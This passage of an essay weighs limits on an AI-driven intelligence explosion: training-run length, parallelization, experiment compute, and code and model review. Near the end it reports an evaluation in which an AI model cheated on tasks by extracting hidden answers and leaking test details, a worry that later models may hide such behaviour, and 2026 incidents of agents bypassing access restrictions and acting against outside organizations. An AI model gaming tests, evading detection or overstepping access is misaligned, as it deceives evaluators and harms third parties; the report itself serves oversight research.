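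The last row of the table depends on how companies use gains in efficiency. If a model takes half as much computing power to train, a company can train it in half the time or train a more capable model in the same time. So far companies have mostly chosen the more capable model. By Emberson and Edelman's estimates, algorithms became about three times as efficient every year while training runs grew longer. If companies keep choosing this way, the cycle stays at 99 days.

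Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI systems that could do all AI research would make progress accelerate even if the company never got another chip. They treat training time and the limited computing power available for experiments as the two main obstacles.

They answer that companies choose the length of a training run by weighing the value of finishing early against the price of computing power and how fast that price is falling. If progress became very fast, a model would be out of date soon after its run ended, so finishing early would be worth much more. A company could also use part of an efficiency gain to shorten the run. If runs take two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could cut the run to a third of that time and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model.

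The formula for the longest worthwhile run supports them. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, tripling in efficiency about every five weeks instead of every year, g would be about 11.3 and the longest worthwhile run would fall from 8.6 months to 32 days. The record since 2020 is weak evidence that companies would keep their runs long, because most runs were still below the limit, and the same reasoning that allowed them to lengthen would make companies shorten them later. However, the incentive to shorten runs appears only after research has sped up, so the first stretch of any acceleration would have to happen while runs still took months.

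Eth and Davidson also calculate how long the training would take in total if each run were shorter than the one before. If the first run lasts T and every later run takes k times as long as its predecessor, where k is below 1, then any number of runs fits into

T + kT + k²T + … = T / (1 − k)

With a first run of two months, this comes to 20 months if each run is 10% shorter than the last, and to 8 months if each is 25% shorter. In the second case, runs would take less than a day after about fifteen rounds. By then the company would have used a sixtyfold gain in efficiency solely to shorten runs. Eth and Davidson concede that there may not be enough gains both to shorten every run and to keep progress accelerating.

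Davidson estimated the delay in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His best guess is that, once AI systems do all the research, software has to double in quality about five times before software progress goes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling. So doubling the speed takes six doublings in software quality instead of five, a delay of about 20%.

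A simulation in the same note gives a longer delay. The table shows how many months pass before the simulated AI system becomes infinitely capable. Nobody expects that to happen, so the date is best read as the point by which some limit outside the model must have taken effect.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
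| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson attributes the difference to when the runs get shorter. The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI systems take over the last of the work. The simulation assumes that full automation arrives while runs still take a month or three. Part of the difference also comes from retraining in the simulation, which takes half of the computing power away from research.

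In both versions, training time delays acceleration without preventing it. But in both, training can also become as fast as the algorithms allow, with no minimum duration.

### Improving the same model again

A company can also put off the long training run for a while. Training usually begins with several months of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. A shorter stage, post-training, then teaches the model particular skills and behaviors. A company can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, or leave the model unchanged and improve its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and breaks up its tasks. Eth and Davidson mention both options, and add that researchers may find ways to modify parts of an existing system without retraining it.

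OpenAI appears to have relied on this for almost three years. In November 2026 it published a measure of how well its pretrained models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, so months-long pretraining runs did not hold progress back much in those years.

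Then pretraining began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since February 2026 the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. A company might return to the slow stage because fewer gains remained from post-training, or because someone had found a better way to pretrain. The faster fall doesn't show how long the runs took, since better methods, more chips and longer runs all reduce the error. OpenAI acknowledges that the text sample is small, and Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, a concern that the measurement itself produced the change in trend.

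So the workaround has served for years at a time, but one company's record can't show that it would serve indefinitely.

### The time between rounds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies what happens if the rounds of improvement cannot become arbitrarily short. He calls the length of a round its "generation time", which runs from an AI system's work on an improvement to the improved system's own first contribution. It varies with the kind of improvement. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, a better pretraining method takes months to yield results, and a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades.

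Most mathematical models of self-improving AI treat it as a continuous process, as Yudkowsky did with his uploads. Ord counts separate rounds instead. If round n takes a time T_n and adds an amount ΔA_n to the system's capability, then capability becomes infinite on a fixed date only when two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Yudkowsky's uploads met both conditions because each doubling took half as long as the one before. Rounds that simply keep getting shorter are not enough. If they took a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, then a quarter, and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no such date, however much each round added.

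Any minimum length for a training run breaks the first condition. Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum, and he expects the ever-shorter training runs that Eth and Davidson describe to reach it. This seems right, since the steps of a run have to happen in order and each takes some time. Nobody knows how long the minimum is, though. If it were a day, a company could still complete 365 rounds in a year.

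He also doubts that the quickest kinds of improvement could replace the slow ones. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably make some gains and then stop improving, because the underlying model stays the same.

But a minimum generation time does not make progress steady. Suppose that each round takes at least 90 days and increases the system's capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after the fifth round, on day 450 at the earliest. The square is arbitrary, and there is no agreed unit for measuring capability. But the example shows that a fixed wait limits how often a company can produce a new generation of AI systems, not how much better each generation is.

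The history of chips is similar. The design cycles Harris remembered from Intel stayed about the same length, but engineers got much more done in each one.

Ord's own expectation is less extreme than the squares. He finds it plausible that each round would improve capability by a fixed proportion. Progress would then speed up while AI systems shorten the rounds, settle at a new constant rate of growth when the rounds can't get any shorter, and later level off. Growth in the middle stage is steady, as the argument from chips predicts, but machines set its rate. Ord warns that even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

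Outsiders need to know how long a company's rounds take to check which stage it is in. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Work that extra researchers cannot share

Ord's model leaves out how many researchers can usefully work within a round. The economist Philip Trammell studies this in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and summarizes the paper in an article for Epoch AI, where he works. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make everything twice. But a second research team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing, because nobody needs to discover the same algorithm twice.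 More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

The usual economic models allow for some waste of this kind, but they assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that hires engineers to lower its production costs. No matter how many it hires, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

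He therefore adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology, for the tools and methods that let people or machines work usefully at the same time. An accurate simulator of the assembly line would be an example, because engineers could test many changes at once. Useful research effort is then the number of researchers a company has or the number it can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. A company with a million agents but only enough separate work for ten thousand gets the output of ten thousand.

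What follows depends on how fast the second number grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as the workforce, the usual models hold.
- If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

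AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the earlier ones knew, and they can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from this. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody has measured how large the effect is. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's paper when they warn that the standard models may fail for extremely large research workforces. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time and recording when the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. The experiment would have to separate this effect from the one in Cunningham and Shetty's apple model, where extra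 agents gain little because the easy improvements have run out. He also suggests studying past speedrun records. If most improvements would have worked in any order, separate groups could have found them at the same time, but improvements that build on one another probably had to come in sequence.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes too far in making the stronger claim that new insights come only in sequence and that adding agents does not speed them up. When most ideas fail, a company that tries fifty at once will usually find a good one sooner than a company that tries them in turn. But the paper does distinguish the number of thinkers from the speed at which each one thinks. An AI system thinking at 100 times human speed could get through a year of consecutive human thoughts in a few days, even if a hundred people thinking at normal speed could not.

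Experiments limit how much faster thinking helps. If ten experiments must run one after another, and each needs a day of thought and a day of computing, the whole series takes 20 days. Thinking 100 times faster cuts this to about 10 days, and after that only shorter experiments help.

A company with many spare computers could also shorten the chain by running every experiment it might want next before it knows the earlier results. If each result can lead to any of three further experiments, doing two steps at once takes 4 experiments instead of 2, and doing ten steps at once takes 29,524 instead of 10. Because the number of experiments grows so quickly, extra computing power can save time this way, but seldom more than a few steps' worth.

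### New chips take as long as before

All these workarounds apply to progress in software. AI systems also improve because companies train and run them on more and better chips, and manufacturing and construction still delay that kind of progress.

The delays may grow. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the computers ready. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and this stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would move the date to about 2035.

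The estimate covers a company's whole stock of computers. A single training run can grow faster than the stock for some years, because the company can give it a larger share of the machines. Once that share can't rise, a larger run has to wait for new buildings, power and chips, however quickly the company's agents think.

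## Computing power as a limit on experiments

Research on AI software needs computers, although it doesn't have to wait for a factory. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it. The computing power for these tests, called experiment compute, comes from chips that must be manufactured, housed and supplied with electricity. A company that added a million agents but no chips might therefore speed up its research very little. The physical processes that supply computers would then set the pace of AI research.

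### Shortage and delay

Researchers may wait for results because they have too few computers or because each experiment takes a long time, and these problems have different remedies. Suppose a company can run ten experiments at a time and each takes a day. If its researchers have ten ideas to test, they will have the results in a day, and being able to run more experiments at once would not get them sooner. If they have 1,000 ideas, testing them all takes 100 days, and being able to run 1,000 experiments at once would cut this to one. More agents make the shortage of computers worse, because they think of more things to test. Better judgment relieves it, since a researcher who can rule out 900 of the ideas in advance needs only ten days to test the rest.

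Chip designers need computing power too, mostly for simulation. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that this was a minor expense for Intel, which is plausible. Chip designers could use the same ordinary computers that manufacturers sold to everyone else, so one company's order hardly strained the supply.

An AI company, by contrast, uses the same specialized chips to run experiments, train commercial models, serve customers and run its agents. It competes for these chips with a few rivals that want as many as they can get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

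Experiments are also a large part of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing takes between 59% and 75% of a leading AI company's research spending. If the share is 67%, doubling the computing power raises the research budget by 67%. If a chip designer spent 5% (an invented figure) of its budget on simulation, doubling its simulation would raise the budget by 5%.

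Even a company with enough money may not find enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, but a company could multiply its agents much faster. Local opposition can also block new data centers, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though the starting share may have been tiny.

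### Substitutes and complements

How much a shortage matters depends on whether research labor can stand in for experiments. Careful thought might replace many of them, or every idea might need its own test however carefully someone has thought about it. Economists express the possibilities with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

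Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor from people or agents, and F is the useful research effort they produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute counts relative to labor.

The remaining symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. It measures how strongly a company that wants to keep its costs down changes its mix of inputs when their prices change. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, then

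σ = (% change in K/L) / (% change in w/r)

for small changes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1 the formula turns into F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose a company's research labor rises from 1 to 100 while its compute stays at 1, and both inputs have equal weight, so that γ is 0.5. With substitutes (σ = 2), research effort becomes

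F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² = 30.25

With complements (σ = 0.5), it becomes

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1 / 0.505 = 1.98

The last line is Amdahl's law for a process in which half of the work becomes a hundred times faster. Another hundredfold increase in labor makes the gap much wider.

| Research labor | Effort with substitutes (σ = 2) | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort with complements (σ = 0.5) |
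|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

If labor and compute are complements, adding labor alone can speed up research only to a ceiling, but that ceiling can be very high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates it for several values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. With equal weights on labor and compute, unlimited labor can make research about 6 times faster if σ is 0.71, 32 times if it is 0.83 and about 1,000 times if it is 0.91. Estimates of σ for labor and capital in other industries correspond to ceilings from about 2 to 100. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which puts the ceiling near the bottom of that range.

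The limit also rises with the supply of computers. If the company's compute grew 3.3-fold in a year, the limit of 2 in the last column would become 6.6. Research would then speed up, but only as fast as the company could add chips.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research labor in that period.

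Much of the data is approximate. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

Experiment compute was the hardest quantity to find. The Information, a news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

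To estimate σ, they compared the companies' use of compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. Taking logarithms turns the production function into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of the line is σ. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose, which happens when compute is a substitute for labor. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 with this plain-compute model.

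They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments that are large relative to the company's biggest training run. The relevant input is no longer compute but the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they can reliably predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large, x is 1,000.

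In this frontier-experiments model, compute became cheaper over the same decade, but training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of a given size relative to them became more expensive, even compared with wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as if labor could not replace them. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

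The two estimates differ because only one assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways.

| Sample or method | σ in the plain-compute model | σ in the frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
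| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way influence between prices and hiring | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, so the inputs are complements in the plain-compute model too. This matters less than it seems, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 300 times the starting pace, and the estimate is not clearly different from 1.

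They don't choose firmly between the models. The plain-compute model uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. That is a reason to doubt the plain-compute model, though not much of a reason to trust the other one, since both may be wrong.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge a particular weakness in the frontier-experiments model. They set research compute at a third of training compute in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes, and every change in experiments per employee comes from hiring. You's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, perhaps partly because he counted different things as research. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but if the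 true ratio drifted over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

### Why better algorithms cancel out

In the frontier-experiments model, better algorithms do not end the shortage, even if they reduce the computing power that each experiment needs.

Suppose a company's largest training run uses 300 units of compute, and it has another 100 units for experiments. It tests ideas at a hundredth of the size of the large run, so each test takes 3 units and it can run 33. Its researchers then double the efficiency of the algorithms. The old tests now take 1.5 units each, so the company could run 66 of them. But its 300-unit run now produces a model that would previously have taken 600 units. A test at a hundredth of that size still takes 3 units, so the company can still run only 33. In the formula for E, efficiency multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out. Chan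 and colleagues include the same caution in their summary of the result.

The company could avoid this by holding its best model at the old level for a while. The large run would then need only 150 units, which leaves 250 for tests at 1.5 units each, or 166 tests. Later it could apply everything it had learned in one big run. But the new ideas would have to work at a size much further from that of any test, so the plan depends on how well small experiments predict large ones.

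### Ways around the shortage

Researchers can already predict some things well from small experiments. They train a series of small models, plot their errors against the computing power used and extend the curve to much larger models. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such predictions, which would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's model. If agents cut the size of a reliable test tenfold while research labor rose a hundredfold, effort in the complements example would grow about 18-fold instead of doubling.

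But the benefit of some ideas depends on the size of the model. The Transformer helps large models much more than small ones, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would have underestimated it. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so fewer and fewer experiments near that size were possible. If algorithmic progress depended on such experiments, he reasons, it should have slowed, but it did not.

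This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the limit, but it has two gaps. The leading companies own a growing share of the world's chips, so each may have lost fewer experiments than the world total suggests. The steady improvement in algorithms is also uncertain, because researchers measured it while training runs were growing. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to software may have required the extra computing power.

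Companies can also use less computing power per experiment without making the experiments smaller. Agents could design each one more carefully, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and speed up the code it runs on. These savings are real but limited. A skeptic can reply that good ideas become harder to find, so once a company has cut all the waste from its experiments, it will need more of them for each new discovery and will slow down again.

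Some improvements need few or no large experiments. For example, researchers can write a better scaffold for an existing model, or have models generate training data whose correctness a program can check. Davidson compares the standard production function to a chain that breaks at its weakest link, and argues that AI progress may need only one good route among several. A company would then use whichever route needed the least computing power.

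Whether one route is enough depends on how the parts of an AI system fit together. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, each using the same amount of computing power. If agents cut the computing power needed for only one of them to a hundredth, the system's total use falls by a factor of just 1.98. They call this a growth spurt, which ends unless agents also start improving the other process. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

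Davidson's broadest objection is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He thinks unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could surely speed up software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, computing power hardly limits the gains from the first hundredfold or thousandfold increase in labor, though it may matter a great deal later. He derives σ from his guess about the ceiling, though, so σ is not evidence for that guess. He accepts that a skeptic could believe in a low ceiling.

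His argument is stronger when he says that economists' estimates come from situations in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Whitfill and Wu's model also treats all labor as alike. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could get much more out of the same computers.

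### Later estimates, and the data that are missing

Nobody has published a better estimate of σ since. Ho and Whitfill tried the middle case, σ = 1, in which each input's weight equals its share of spending. If two thirds of spending goes to compute, a hundredfold increase in labor raises research effort only 4.6-fold. On their figures, this brings every estimate of the returns to AI research below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating.

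In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, presents a model that leaves out experiment compute, but notes that it could hold back AI progress.

AI companies have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents, and how this changes over time. These figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio. They would not show what a company could achieve with a very different mix, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much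 more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labor is probably too small a change to learn much from. In the example with equal weights, it raises research effort by 46% if the inputs are substitutes with a σ of 2, and by 33% if they are complements with a σ of 0.5. A noisy experiment could easily fail to detect that difference, and a manager estimating by guesswork almost certainly would. Ten times the labor raises effort to 4.3 times its original level if the inputs are substitutes, and to 1.8 times if they are complements. Companies could test a change that large by running ten times as many agents, though few could hire ten times as many people for a test.

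The assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates needs its own test. Ho and Whitfill propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and checking how well they work in large ones. A company could also look back at the changes it adopted over several years and record the smallest experiment that would have correctly predicted each result. If experiments of the same absolute size were still enough to predict the results while the largest runs grew a hundredfold, the plain-compute model would be closer to the truth. If the necessary experiments also grew a hundredfold, computing power would be a hard limit. Outsiders can do little of this, because checking a prediction about the largest models takes enough computing power to train one.

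## Checking and approval in chips and in AI development

With enough computing power, an AI company could run more experiments and train more models, but someone would still have to decide which results to trust and which models to release. Chip companies make a comparable decision at sign-off, before they pay for manufacturing.

AI companies spread approval over several decisions. Programmers review each other's changes to shared code, research leaders accept or reject findings, and managers decide whether to continue a training run and whether to release a model to customers. The managers' decisions are the closest counterpart to sign-off in chip design. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research in closed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

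### Four points of comparison

The table sets sign-off beside two kinds of approval in AI development. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Chip sign-off | Review of a code change | Approval of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an undetected fault | New masks, weeks of delay, perhaps lost sales | Usually small | Anything from trivial to very large, partly for outsiders |
| Repair after release | Slow: usually a respin | Quick | Quick for many faults, impossible for some |
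| Formal standard to check against | Mostly | Partly: automated tests | Hardly any |
| Who answers for it | The company that pays for manufacture | The reviewer and the team | The company's leaders, with oversight by the board |

If a chip company misses a fault at sign-off, it usually has to pay for a respin. Most faults in an AI model do far less damage, because a wrong answer in a chat is seldom very harmful. But an agent that can run code on the internet may break into other people's computers, and some of the harm then falls on organizations that had no say in approving the agent.

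An AI company can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers within days, whereas nobody can rewire a finished chip in a customer's phone. Checking before release therefore matters less for many faults in AI models, but there are serious exceptions. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and a patch can't undo a break-in that has already happened. A false research finding is also hard to correct, because later experiments may build on it before anyone notices.

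A model can also do harm before release, during training or testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the highest risk level, called Critical, even if the company never plans to release it.

Formal standards help chip designers much more than AI developers, because programs can check most of what chip sign-off requires, while a general AI model has no full specification to check against. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to laws in California and the European Union and to an international standard, ISO 42001. That standard describes how an organization should manage AI risks, so a company can follow it perfectly and still produce a model that behaves badly.

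Some developers are turning to safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough. A safety case organizes the judgment but does not make it formal, because someone still has to read the argument and decide whether it is convincing.

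Chip sign-off and model approval are most alike in who is responsible for the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's plan also names internal councils that review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

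An AI company has less reason than a chip company to catch every fault in advance, but it has more trouble automating the checks.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged (added to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

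The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold gain. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with no limit on developers' AI spending.

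Whatever the cause, the total volume of work to review grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing it grew only 1.5-fold, so each person's load about doubled. The company responded mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
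| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

About nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review, while the number with a written human comment rose by only about two thirds. These are rough estimates that combine the shares above with the growth in volume.

Human checking became the slow stage. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Bad code does not seem to explain the delay, since these changes went through no more rounds of revision than others. Across the company, the time from starting a change to merging it also rose.

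Human review slowed the company down for a while, but volume still tripled because the company then let so much of the work bypass its reviewers. If those reviewers were already fully occupied in early 2025 and their load stayed the same, volume could have grown only about 1.5-fold had the company kept the old share of human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality afterwards. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not make unusually many bug fixes after their AI-written changes. But these measures don't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, and some defects take more than a few months to cause trouble.

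Programmers disagree about whether to reduce human review of code further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the full benefit of AI, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken an extreme position by instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

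### When passing the tests is not enough

A company that replaces reviewers with automated tests needs tests that catch what a good reviewer would catch. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu and two colleagues tried to measure the difference between tests and reviewers. They had four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes. These were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from such projects, and most had passed its automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

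The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the problem.

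The agents may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt, without the chance to respond to criticism that human programmers usually get, and METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better. The gap between the tests and the maintainers' standard is the more lasting finding, because it depends on what the tests leave out.

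Experienced maintainers approved 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. They rejected the rest partly because they could not run the usual automated checks and the code was old. If people apply the standard this unevenly, it is hard to write a program that applies it for them.

### Tests that a model can cheat

A chip layout does not influence the program that checks it, but an AI agent can exploit weaknesses in its own test. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

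METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

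| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every attempt in which a model cheated as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting those attempts as successes clearly overestimates it. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

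With the independent measurement in doubt, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not fully automate AI research. This judgment may well be correct, but it rested partly on figures from the company whose model METR was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

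A clean result when the test is repeated on a later AI model would not necessarily show that the problem is gone. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported so much bad behavior, because this suggests that its monitoring works. If future models appear to misbehave much less often, METR says it could become more concerned, since they may have learned to avoid detection. In chip design, by contrast, when an engineer fixes a timing violation and the next check finds nothing, the violation is almost certainly gone.

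### The pauses of 2026

AI companies delayed training and releases several times in 2026 even though their researchers and computers were ready. They did so because AI agents had bypassed access restrictions and, in some cases, acted against outside organizations without authorization.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and to monitor more of what its models do.

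Some work stopped for longer. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving a forthcoming model called Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments during the year.

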